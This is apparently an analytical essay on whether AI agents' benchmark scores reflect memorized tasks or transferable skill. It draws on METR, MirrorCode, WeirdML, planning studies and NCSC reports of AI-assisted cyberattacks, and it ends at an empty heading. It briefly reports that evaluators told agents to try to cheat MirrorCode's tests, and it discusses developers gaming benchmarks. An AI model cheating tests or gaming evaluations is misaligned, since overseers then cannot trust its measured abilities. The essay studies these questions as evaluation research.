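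The small changes for the other models are weaker evidence against recall than they seem. METR compared all tasks with private tasks, not public tasks with private ones, and only 34 of the 228 tasks (15%) counted as public. If recall raised a model's success on those tasks by 20 points, its average success across the whole set would rise by only about 3 points. For many recent models, the drop was larger in the 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed four times out of five. Recall could explain the larger drop, but so could more noise.

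### How many tasks are really public?

METR's critics put the number of compromised tasks much higher. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin also identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original test. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. This suggests that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks were at some risk of contamination, compared with the 18% (28 of 157) that METR counts as public.

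Much of the disagreement is about what counts as public. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that HCAST has four privacy labels:

- Only METR has seen and used a "fully private" task, as far as it knows.
- A "public problem" is available online, but its solution isn't.
- A "public solution" is online together with the problem.
- An "easy to memorize" task has a public solution that a model could learn particularly easily.

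Witkin's two thirds includes everything except the first group. Of the 97 HCAST tasks in the original test, 32 were fully private, so 65 (67%) had some public material. This is close to Witkin's estimate, even though Witkin counted task families, which vary in size.

METR's count of 28 public tasks probably covers only those it published itself, since it notes that every public listing includes a request that developers not train on the examples. METR has removed only 15 tasks since the original test, so unless it has changed the labels, at least 50 of the current HCAST tasks must have some material online. The private-only comparison therefore probably still included 20 or more tasks that could have appeared in models' training data, most likely without the solutions.

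Witkin goes further and argues that tasks with public solutions are almost certainly in the training data and that this inflated models' performance. Many of them probably are, but that doesn't necessarily mean performance was inflated, because a capable model might have solved them without seeing the solutions.

Familiarity also affects how long people take on the tasks. Witkin cites a check in which METR's own engineers fixed problems in METR's code 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired to set the baseline times, who had little background knowledge of the work. A model that has already seen a project's code may therefore be compared with people who are seeing it for the first time, which would make its time horizon look long even if it had memorized no answers.

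### Forecasts from the fully private tasks

The task contributor also recalculated METR's trend using only the fully private HCAST tasks. The first calculation predicted that a model would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month of work (167 hours) in mid-2039, about a decade later than the forecast from all the tasks. If that forecast were right, familiar tasks would have been responsible for much of the apparent progress.

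METR's researchers found that the contributor, by keeping only HCAST tasks, had mistakenly dropped the very short SWAA tasks, which are also private. The oldest models can't do longer tasks, so without SWAA they had no measurable horizon and the trend covered far fewer years. With the SWAA tasks restored, the forecast moved to mid-2030, only about half a year later than with all the tasks. For models from GPT-4o onward, it moved to mid-2029, about two years later than with all the tasks.

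So the public tasks may have made progress look somewhat faster, but the estimate is very rough. According to a METR author's reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, using 32 tasks instead of 170 makes the margins of error about 2.3 times wider. Losing the older models makes them another 3 times wider, or almost 7 times in all. In METR's most restricted version, which left out both SWAA and RE-Bench, the 80% range for when AI could complete a month-long task was early 2026 to mid-2047. That range is too wide to show whether familiarity has a large effect.

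Even if the tasks were perfectly secret, a developer could use published descriptions of them to train a model on similar tasks, as may have happened with the ARC-AGI puzzles. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the HCAST paper describes what each task is about. Many of those that take a person between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. Removing the public tasks would not reveal training on similar ones. Such training could also happen by accident, since developers have their own reasons to improve models at cybersecurity and machine learning.

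### Searching for the traits of easy tasks

If models do better on familiar kinds of work, tasks close to their training data should be easier for them than you would expect from how long the tasks take humans. In June 2026, an analyst with access to METR's tasks tried to test this and related ideas. GPT-5.4 explored the software environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and graded the task on about 25 mostly yes-or-no traits. These included whether the task resembled work that frontier models had probably trained on, such as ordinary coding or debugging, whether known methods were enough to solve it, and whether an agent could easily check its own progress.

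The analyst then needed a measure of difficulty that didn't just reflect length. METR's curve gives an expected success rate for each model on each task, so the analyst used the residual, which is the difference between the expected rate and the real one:

residual = expected success rate − actual success rate

Suppose the curve predicts a 60% chance of success on a two-hour task, but the model succeeds 90% of the time. The residual is minus 30 points, so the task is easier for the model than its length suggests. The analyst averaged the residuals of four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and looked for task traits associated with low averages.

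The three traits the analyst had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Among the wider set, only one trait had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction: whether the agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three measures. With so many traits tested, it could easily be due to chance.

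This is some evidence against the simple view that familiarity explains most of what agents can do. But the test was weak in several ways. GPT-5.4 had to guess what other companies' models were trained on, and a yes-or-no answer can't show differences of degree. The human times are noisy, and the tasks are all software work that a computer can grade, so they may not differ enough in familiarity for an effect to show up.

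The method can also miss effects of familiarity, because a residual can show only why one task is easier than another of the same length. METR fits each model's curve to its results on the same tasks, so if familiarity raised success on all of them equally, the curve would be higher and the residuals would stay the same. If long tasks tend to be less familiar than short ones, the fitted effect of length would include the effect of familiarity.

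The analyst still thinks familiarity matters. After reading many records of agents at work, the analyst's best guess is that knowing the general approach to a problem helps a lot and knowing the details helps more. The other likely advantage is being able to improve a solution in small steps while watching a score, which would fit Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench. These are impressions that the analyst's own data did not confirm.

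### Rebuilding a program without its source code

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, uses much larger tasks. An agent has to rebuild an entire existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs range from small command-line utilities to interpreters for programming languages. Epoch AI describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. The agent receives the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read.
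2. It tries different inputs and studies the outputs to work out anything the documentation leaves unclear.
3. It designs and writes its own version in a given programming language, checking it against the visible tests along the way. It has no internet access.
4. The evaluators move the agent's code to a separate environment without the original program and run hundreds or thousands of tests. The output has to match the original's exactly in every one.

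On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing a table of the right answers. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded against the current setup.

In the best-known example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for analyzing evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that the same work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case involving dates.

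Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and came within 1% on four more. They had the most trouble with ruff, a tool for checking Python code, and struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library. When the benchmark was released in June, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

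### Success did not follow signs of memorization

The target programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results, though it may have contributed to them.

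This is better evidence than METR's private-only comparison because it concerns what models remember, rather than just what is available online. It suggests that detectable memory of a program's code was neither necessary nor sufficient for rebuilding it. But like any probe of a model's memory, the screen could have missed code that the models remembered.

The comparison also doesn't account for difficulty. Popular programs tend to appear more often in training data, and some are large and complicated. Suppose memory raised an agent's chance of rebuilding a very hard program from 5% to 20%, while its chance on an easier, unmemorized program was 70%. The agent would usually fail on the memorized program and succeed on the other, even though memory had helped it considerably. To measure how much memory helps, researchers would need new programs with unpublished code that match the old ones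 in size and complexity. MirrorCode has three private programs, which is too few for this.

### The same program in Go and Ada

Changing the programming language makes memorized code less useful. The current leaderboard uses 15 of the larger programs and generally requires each to be written in both Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which is much rarer in training data. An agent that remembers a program's source code in Go would have to translate it into Ada, which takes some understanding of how the code works.

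The program and its tests are the same in both languages, so comparing results between the two would be a fairly well-matched test of how much familiarity with the language matters. The leaderboard averages each model's results over both languages, so it doesn't show the difference. But Clark reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each rebuilt gotree in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400, which they could not have done by reproducing the original Go code from memory.

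Memory could still have helped, because a model may remember how a program is organized or which unusual cases it handles, and this knowledge is useful in any language. Ada is also an ordinary programming language, unlike Brainfuck, so it is a fairly mild test of novelty.

### New programs from familiar parts

Clark sees MirrorCode as evidence that agents can navigate an unfamiliar environment, since they work out what a program does by experimenting with it. But a reader commenting on Epoch AI's announcement argues that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with plenty of examples in the training data, so an agent can split the job into small, familiar pieces.

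Both can be true. The agent may not know what a particular program does until it experiments, but it has seen thousands of functions that read a file or sort a table. The comment is less reassuring about safety than it sounds, because much real software also consists of standard parts, and an agent that can assemble them for 14 hours without losing track of the task could do harmful work as well as useful work.

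MirrorCode also shows how much a time horizon depends on the type of task. Even the low estimate for gotree, two weeks (about 80 working hours), is more than six times Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's tasks. The models are different and the human time is a guess, but the difference is large. METR has suggested that this may be because MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification to check their work against, and because companies may already train models on similar tasks.

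The first reason doesn't depend on recall. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, MirrorCode's lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, explains that a precise specification lets an agent measure its progress, so it can keep working for a very long time. Most long projects don't come with a working copy of the finished product. A METR employee quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* acknowledges that MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the tasks already in METR's suite. The second reason would make this kind of task familiar, even to a model that had never seen the programs. Nobody has yet separated the two reasons, which would take long tasks with vague goals and equally long ones with precise goals, each in both familiar and unfamiliar areas.

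### Time horizons on deliberately strange tasks

WeirdML is a set of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one of them, a model has to write a program that learns to recognize shapes from 1,000 labeled examples. Each example is a set of 512 points on a plane, some of which form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, while the rest are noise. The program has two minutes to run.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to these tasks. A model can pass at five levels of difficulty, from 25% to 95% accuracy, each with its own human completion time. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 4.8 months, give or take about a month.

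Models have improved at almost the same pace on METR's tasks. The seven-month figure uses data going back to 2019, but since 2023 the doubling time on METR's current tasks has been 131 days, or about 4.3 months. If models were improving on METR's tasks mainly by memorizing more of them, progress on unusual tasks should have been much slower. It was at most slightly slower, by a difference well within the margins of error.

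The human times are the weak point because nobody measured them. The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to pay people to do the tasks, so four AI models estimated how long a typical researcher would need. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. For three of the tasks, the models' estimates were 3 to 8 times as long as the creator's own, with the largest differences at the highest accuracy levels. Adjusting for this lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months and brings the horizons close to METR's, which may be a coincidence. The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons because an error that multiplied every human time by the same amount would not change it.

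The time a task takes a person was also an inconsistent guide to its difficulty for models. When the creator fitted separate curves for GPT-5, its horizon was shorter at the high accuracy levels than at the low ones. The post suggests that models have a bigger advantage on tasks that mostly require writing a lot of routine code than on tasks that take a clever idea, even if both would take a person equally long. Familiarity could explain this, because models have seen routine code the most. The pattern could also come from errors in the estimated times or from fitting curves to so few tasks.

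The tasks are also less novel than they look, because a model can often handle the strange data with standard machine-learning methods it knows well. WeirdML is therefore good evidence that progress doesn't depend on remembering particular tasks, but it can't show how well models would do without familiar methods.

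## Can memorized competence carry over to open-ended work?

An agent can solve one of WeirdML's strange tasks by applying standard machine-learning methods, without remembering the answer or inventing anything new. Many successes on novel tasks are like this. What they imply about danger depends on how the agent used its training and whether the same approach would work on open-ended projects, where nobody has specified the steps or exactly what counts as success.

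### Recall, application, combination and invention

A model can use what it learned in at least four ways:

| Use of training | What the model already has | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The answer | An agent fixes a bug in Django by writing out the official patch from memory. |
| Application | A procedure for this kind of problem | A shop's private website is slow because it asks the database about each order separately. The agent replaces these requests with a single one, which is a textbook fix. |
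| Combination | Several procedures, but no plan for joining them | An agent makes a delivery app work without a signal. It has to store changes on the phone, upload them later and merge conflicting edits, and work out how these parts affect one another. |
| Invention | General knowledge, but no procedure that works | No published method compresses a company's sensor data enough, so the agent devises a new way to represent the data. |

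By definition, recall can't solve a novel task, but the other three can. A high score on novel tasks therefore doesn't show that a model can invent. The agents that wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code mostly combined things they knew, and the agents that rebuilt whole programs in MirrorCode probably did too.

The boundaries between applying a known method, combining known parts and inventing something new aren't sharp. If someone has published a guide to building offline delivery apps, an agent that builds one may only be following the guide, and an outsider who can't search the training data wouldn't know. Human inventions also tend to combine older parts, so an unusual enough combination is an invention.

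### Chollet's case against trusting skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that high scores predict performance on new work. Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills from limited knowledge and experience. Developers can raise a system's skill at a given task as high as they like by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score doesn't show how well the system would handle other tasks.

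People rarely notice this distinction in one another. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with general abilities that would also help with other tasks. We can't conclude the same about a strong chess program, because its programmers may have done the learning.

Suppose two agents are equally skilled at fixing bugs, each fixing 80% of those in a test, but one trained on a million similar bugs and the other on a hundred. The second agent would probably do better on a new kind of software with only a few examples to learn from, but we couldn't predict that from the test scores.

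Chollet also describes degrees of generalization. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalization covers a whole field of activity, including situations the system's developers couldn't have foreseen, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A fair test of the broader kinds needs tasks that are new to the developers as well as the system, because developers can otherwise build their own knowledge of the tasks into the system.

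This argument shows that skill doesn't prove learning ability, but it doesn't show that today's models lack that ability. In 2019, developers usually trained a system for one game or one type of image. They now train a single model on a vast range of work, and the skills it gains from that training could cover most of what a user, or an attacker, wants.

The distinction still matters for Chollet's own puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. But a system that is expensive to run doesn't necessarily need many examples. Because models now score near the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, *PotARCin* (2026) uses a more direct test, which checks whether a model that has inferred a puzzle's rule can also use the rule in closely related ways.

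### Altered tasks since 2023

Researchers have also looked for transfer by changing a known task just enough that a memorized answer no longer works. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared GPT-4 and other models on standard tasks and on versions with a changed assumption, such as rotated directions in a spatial problem. The models did substantially worse on the changed versions. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check that it had understood the change, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop. In most cases, though, the models still did better than chance, so they had learned something more general than the standard answers.

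A well-known series of planning tests uses Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested models on 600 of these puzzles and on 600 disguised ones, called Mystery Blocksworld, which have the same logical structure but obscure wording. A conventional planning program, which works from the rules alone, solved every disguised puzzle.

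Early language models solved at most a few percent of the disguised puzzles. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). It solved 37.3% when random names replaced the published disguise. The model may have seen the published disguise in training, or random names may be harder to keep track of.

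Newer models plan much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more standard planning tasks than the best specialized programs, including the winners of a 2023 international competition. Its score fell when the names in the tasks were obscured, but it kept much of its ability. It used far more time and energy than the specialized programs. Language models can therefore plan without familiar words, contrary to earlier claims, although familiar words still help them.

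Some of the earlier drops may have had causes other than unfamiliarity. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that several studies compared questions about real facts with a different set of questions about invented ones, or rewrote the passages in ways that moved the evidence. These differences can affect difficulty as well as familiarity. *MemoReason* isolates the effect of memory better by keeping the task the same and changing only how familiar the people, places and things in it are.

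Models also still struggle with open-ended "what if" questions, which require tracing the consequences of a changed fact through many connected causes. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of six models but remained far from perfect. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable laws govern what follows. The weaker results on other scenarios could be a failure of transfer, but long chains of social or historical consequences are hard to predict even for people who know the subject well.

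### Tracing answers back to training documents

Altered tasks can reveal a drop in a model's score without revealing what the model relied on. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the training documents that made a model's answers more likely. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

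The obvious method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect instead:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is its error on document x, and f measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer. The term ∇L describes how training on the document pushes the parameters, and ∇f describes how the answer's likelihood changes as they move. H, the curvature of the overall training error, corrects for how easily the parameters can move in each direction. The result estimates how much more likely the answer would become if the document counted slightly more in training.

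They calculated this for 5 million documents and 80 questions per model, half of them factual and half simple mathematics. For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematics questions, the answer appeared in those documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

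The influential documents for math questions often explained a method. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, they included a JavaScript function that divides the change in y by the change in x. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that had different numbers. Superficial resemblance probably doesn't explain this, because the pattern was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

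This is good evidence that models can learn a procedure from documents and apply it to new numbers. It is much weaker evidence that they can combine procedures or invent new ones, because the shared influence appeared within one type of problem and mostly not between types. Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the intermediate steps, and the documents containing those answers weren't especially influential.

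### New constructions in mathematics

The 2026 results in mathematics are better evidence of invention. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a longstanding problem about how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Models can therefore do more than rearrange published proofs, at least in mathematics.

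Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can easily check a proof. OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. With a checker like this, a model can succeed even if its ideas are usually wrong. If one attempt in 100 works and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), which the checker will identify.

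Much open-ended work has no such checker. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. A model with 300 such ideas, one of them good, would have no quick way to identify the good one. The mathematical results show that models can form new approaches, but they are weak evidence of how models would do at work where bad ideas are hard to recognize.

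### Greenblatt's middle position

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes a position between these two cases in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He argues that agents are strongest on software tasks that are easy to check, take few resources to check, and need few new ideas. As of March 2026, he guessed that the best agents had a time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be only four times as long.

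When work is easy to check, developers can train models on similar tasks and agents can check their own work, the two benefits METR suggested for MirrorCode. An agent writes tests, tries something, sees what fails and tries again, so it can usually recover from a bad decision.

Greenblatt thinks the second benefit matters more. Some tasks are easy for a developer to grade in training but hard for the agent to check while working. If practice in training were the main reason for success, agents should do nearly as well on these tasks as on ones they can check themselves. His impression is that they do much worse. If measurements confirmed this, it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity explains most of what agents can do.

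His own trials fit the pattern. On two software projects that he estimated would take a person 3 to 30 years, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work each. On a research task to improve something already well optimized, they made only about a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas or deciding which to pursue. He doesn't name the projects, so nobody else can check these estimates.

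One reply to the post questions whether these tasks are really long. An agent rebuilding a program can fix one failing test at a time, and so could a large team of people who each spent only a few days on the project. On this view, the agents' horizon is a few days or a week. Greenblatt largely agreed, but replied that agents with a one-week horizon in this sense could still greatly speed up AI research.

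Another reader drew a conclusion closer to Chollet's, arguing that language models have a huge number of simple rules of thumb, each less general than the ones people use. Difficult tasks used to look like proof of general intelligence because people assumed that only general rules could solve them. The reader argued that this assumption looks wrong now that models complete enormous software projects but still lack good research judgment.

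### A chain of ten steps

Long projects make small differences in reliability matter. Suppose an agent has to complete ten familiar steps, each of which works 98% of the time, and any failure ruins the project. If the failures are independent, its chance of success is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%

Now replace one step with an unfamiliar one that works only 20% of the time:

0.98⁹ × 0.20 ≈ 0.17, or 17%

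Perfecting the nine familiar steps would raise this only to 20%. The agent would get almost full marks on a benchmark of familiar steps, but that benchmark would leave out the step that decides the outcome. This is the strongest argument for paying attention to scores on novel tasks.

Retries can greatly change the result. If the agent can tell when a step has failed and try it again without harm, the chance that the step works within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is its chance of working on one attempt.

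| Attempts allowed per step | Unfamiliar step works (%) | Whole project works (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 89 | 89 |
| 20 | 99 | 99 |

An agent that usually fails the unfamiliar step almost always finishes the project if it gets 20 attempts. Greenblatt therefore expects error recovery to lengthen time horizons greatly. For the same reason, a low score from single attempts can badly understate what an agent will achieve.

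But the table assumes that each attempt has the same, independent chance of success. A score of 20% could also mean that the agent always succeeds on one unfamiliar problem in five and never on the rest. Retries would then leave the project's chance of success at 20%. Evaluators can tell which is the case by running each task many times. Greenblatt notes that in practice a 50% success rate mostly reflects agents being able to do some tasks and not others.

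A reply to his post supports the same conclusion with a calculation. If tasks were chains of equally reliable steps, the length an agent can complete half the time should be about 6.6 times the length it can complete 90% of the time (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9). Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 was years to decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%. Even one working year is about 50 times one working week. The reply suggests that some tasks contain a part that needs a new idea or good judgment, which the agent can't get past by trying again. Greenblatt agreed that such tasks exist.

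Retries also depend on the quality of the check. Suppose a check accepts all correct work but also lets through a fraction f of the failures. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted work is correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If an agent retries a step that succeeds 20% of the time until a check passes, the accepted result is right 71% of the time when the check misses one failure in ten, and only 33% when it misses half. Even software tests miss many failures. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites METR's finding that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be good enough to merge into the project. Some steps also can't be retried, because a mistake such as deleting a database that has no backup can't be undone.

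### Familiar attacks at scale

The argument so far assumes that danger comes from hard, unfamiliar projects, but an attacker may not need to attempt any. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right thing to measure when the task is all that anyone wants from the system. This applies to a criminal who only wants to break into poorly protected networks.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described this kind of harm in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents' tools gave attackers no abilities they couldn't already have had. But compared with people working without them, the agents were faster, searched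 more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers. A forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years could now turn up in minutes.

Scale can also make up for poor reliability. Suppose an attack has the 17% chance of success from the ten-step example. An attacker who fails against one company can try another, and with ten independent targets, the chance of getting into at least one is about 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰). The attacker can succeed without solving the unfamiliar step by finding a target where it isn't a problem.

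So a model that scores high on familiar tasks and low on novel ones, like the invented model A, could already be dangerous. A safety team that waited for the novel score to rise would miss this danger. Skill at familiar tasks helps defenders too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. The NCSC also said that standard security practices would prevent nearly everything it had seen, but many organizations don't follow them.

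The finding only partly weakens the case for novel tests. The weaknesses were familiar, but each victim's network was presumably new to the agent, so it had to apply known methods to a system it hadn't seen. A test on private networks would measure that ability, even if every weakness in it were old. As far as anyone could tell, the attacks didn't require the agent to invent new methods. But the agency can report only the attacks that it and others have noticed, and a new method might be harder to spot.

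A week later, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The test reportedly contained no deliberately planted flaw, so the models apparently had to find an unintended one. They could still have done so by known methods, since a systematic search can uncover a new flaw without any new ideas.

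### Research that needs new ideas

Defenders of novelty as a danger signal can reply that some risks require new ideas. The clearest example is automated AI research, which could speed up progress in every other dangerous ability. Models would reach Anthropic's threshold for it only if they could replace even the researchers whose job is to come up with new ideas.

Greenblatt thinks that most AI research is unlike the tasks agents do best. Researchers need judgment to choose an idea, design the experiment and interpret the results. Experiments can also be very expensive, so an agent can't make 20 attempts at a training run that uses much of a company's computing power. Some of the work suits agents, such as writing a fast version of a precisely specified design, building internal tools or running small experiments with clear results. Agents that did only this work would speed research up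 until something else became the bottleneck.

The main disagreement is over how much invention AI research needs. Greenblatt believes that much current progress comes from fairly unexciting work, and that very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could speed it up a lot. Partly for that reason, he nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. The reader whose view is closer to Chollet's objects that AI companies pay enormous premiums for people with good research judgment when they could hire many more ordinary engineers. If Greenblatt is right, combining known methods may be enough to speed up progress dangerously, and a test of invention would detect the danger too late. On the reader's view, agents could become superb at routine engineering while people still had to do the hardest part of research.

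The ability to invent research ideas is also hard to track, because it can take months to find out whether an idea is good. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns that ability at hard-to-check work, such as coming up with research ideas, may build up unnoticed and then seem to appear suddenly. Its author has been building benchmarks that measure partial progress on such work, so that people can see improvement before the ideas are good enough to use.

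## Do novel-task scores predict autonomous work better than standard benchmarks?

AI companies have begun to measure how much research their models do without help. In principle, researchers could use these measurements, rather than another test, to check whether scores on novel tasks predict this work better than scores on familiar ones.

### What a fair test would be

For each model in a group, let F be its score on familiar tasks and N its score on novel ones. Let Y be an outcome outside the tests, such as the share of a company's research tasks that the model completes alone. A regression finds the values of a, b and c that bring this forecast closest to the real outcomes:

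Y = a + bF + cN

Here c is how much higher Y tends to be for a model that scores one point higher on novel tasks than another model with the same familiar score. If c is clearly above zero, the novel score helps predict Y even when the familiar score is already known.

The gap doesn't need its own term. If G is the gap, F − N, then N is F − G, and the equation becomes:

Y = a + (b + c)F − cG

The gap's coefficient is −c, so for anyone who already knows F, the gap adds information only if N does. If c is 0.5 and F is fixed, a gap that is 10 points smaller means N is 10 points higher, which raises the forecast by 5 points.

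A linear model can predict autonomous work (Y) from scores on familiar tasks (F) and novel tasks (N) as Y = a + bF + cN. If the gap is G = F − N, replacing F with N + G gives Y = a + (b + c)N + bG. At a given novel-task score, a smaller gap therefore predicts more autonomous work only if b is negative. That would mean that, among AI systems with the same novel-task score, those with higher familiar-task scores tend to do less autonomous work, which is hard to believe.

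The two tests also need to be about equally precise, because a regression gives a noisy score less weight. Specific Labs' ten private tasks would probably look useless next to the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, even if novelty were all that mattered. If every model scores about 95 on the familiar test, the error is reversed, and N will look like the better predictor simply because F barely varies. A better comparison for a novel test is a hard familiar one like Terminal-Bench, which ranked six agents in almost the same order as tasks in obscure programming languages did.

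F, N and Y also tend to rise from one generation of models to the next, so almost any score, and even the release date, will seem to predict Y. A stricter test would be to fit the equation to older models, use it to predict Y for newer ones, and check whether including N makes the errors smaller.

### Why a few models can't settle it

Models that do well on familiar tasks usually do well on novel ones too, so it is hard to tell which score is doing the predicting. If F and N have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated coefficient grows by this factor:

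1 / (1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.95, the variance inflation factor is 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of that, about 3.2.

Suppose a researcher has 20 models, each set of scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the forecasts typically miss by 5 points. If F and N were uncorrelated, the 95% margin of error on c would be about ±0.24. If their correlation were 0.95, the margin would be about ±0.78, and the researcher could easily miss a true value of 0.5 that would have been obvious with the smaller margin. Reducing the margin to ±0.24 at that correlation would take about 200 models.

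A correlation of 0.95 is plausible. Across the six models that Deng and colleagues tested on both public and private code, the two scores have a correlation of 0.93, which inflates the variance more than sevenfold. Across Sharma and colleagues' six agents, the correlation between SWE-bench Verified and the obscure languages is only 0.71, which doubles the variance. The second pair of tests would be more useful for this purpose, but six agents are far too few to estimate three numbers reliably.

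Researchers could learn more from a small group of models by choosing ones with similar scores on familiar tasks but different scores on novel ones. Four models nearly tied on DeepSWE but were almost 35 points apart on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Because their DeepSWE scores were so close, those scores couldn't explain any difference in how much real work the models did alone. However, with only four models, such a difference could easily be due to chance, and ExpertCrowd-SWE was harder as well as more novel.

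### The factor that benchmarks share

The high correlations suggest that many benchmarks partly measure the same thing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, built a statistical framework on this idea. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark k a difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Cₘ − Dₖ)))

Each benchmark has its own slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. An easier benchmark can distinguish a weak model from a very weak one when both score 0% on a hard benchmark. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the framework can put all the models on one scale, even two that have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method.

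In this framework, a model has no separate skill at novel tasks, and F and N are both noisy readings of C. The regression could still find that N helps, because two readings give a better estimate of C than one. If noise were the only reason F and N correlated at 0.95 instead of 1, and Y depended only on C, then b and c would both be about 0.49 (with all three measured on the same scale). A positive c is therefore not enough to support the novel-score claim. The researcher should also replace N with a second familiar test of the same length and difficulty. If that test improves the forecast just as much, the improvement from N was not due to novelty.

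One number may not be enough to describe a model, though. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not in WeirdML, the set of strange machine-learning tasks. Skill at unusual tasks may have been growing separately. The difference could also arise because models take WeirdML without outside tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in recent training, or because there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to check.

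### METR's November 2026 update

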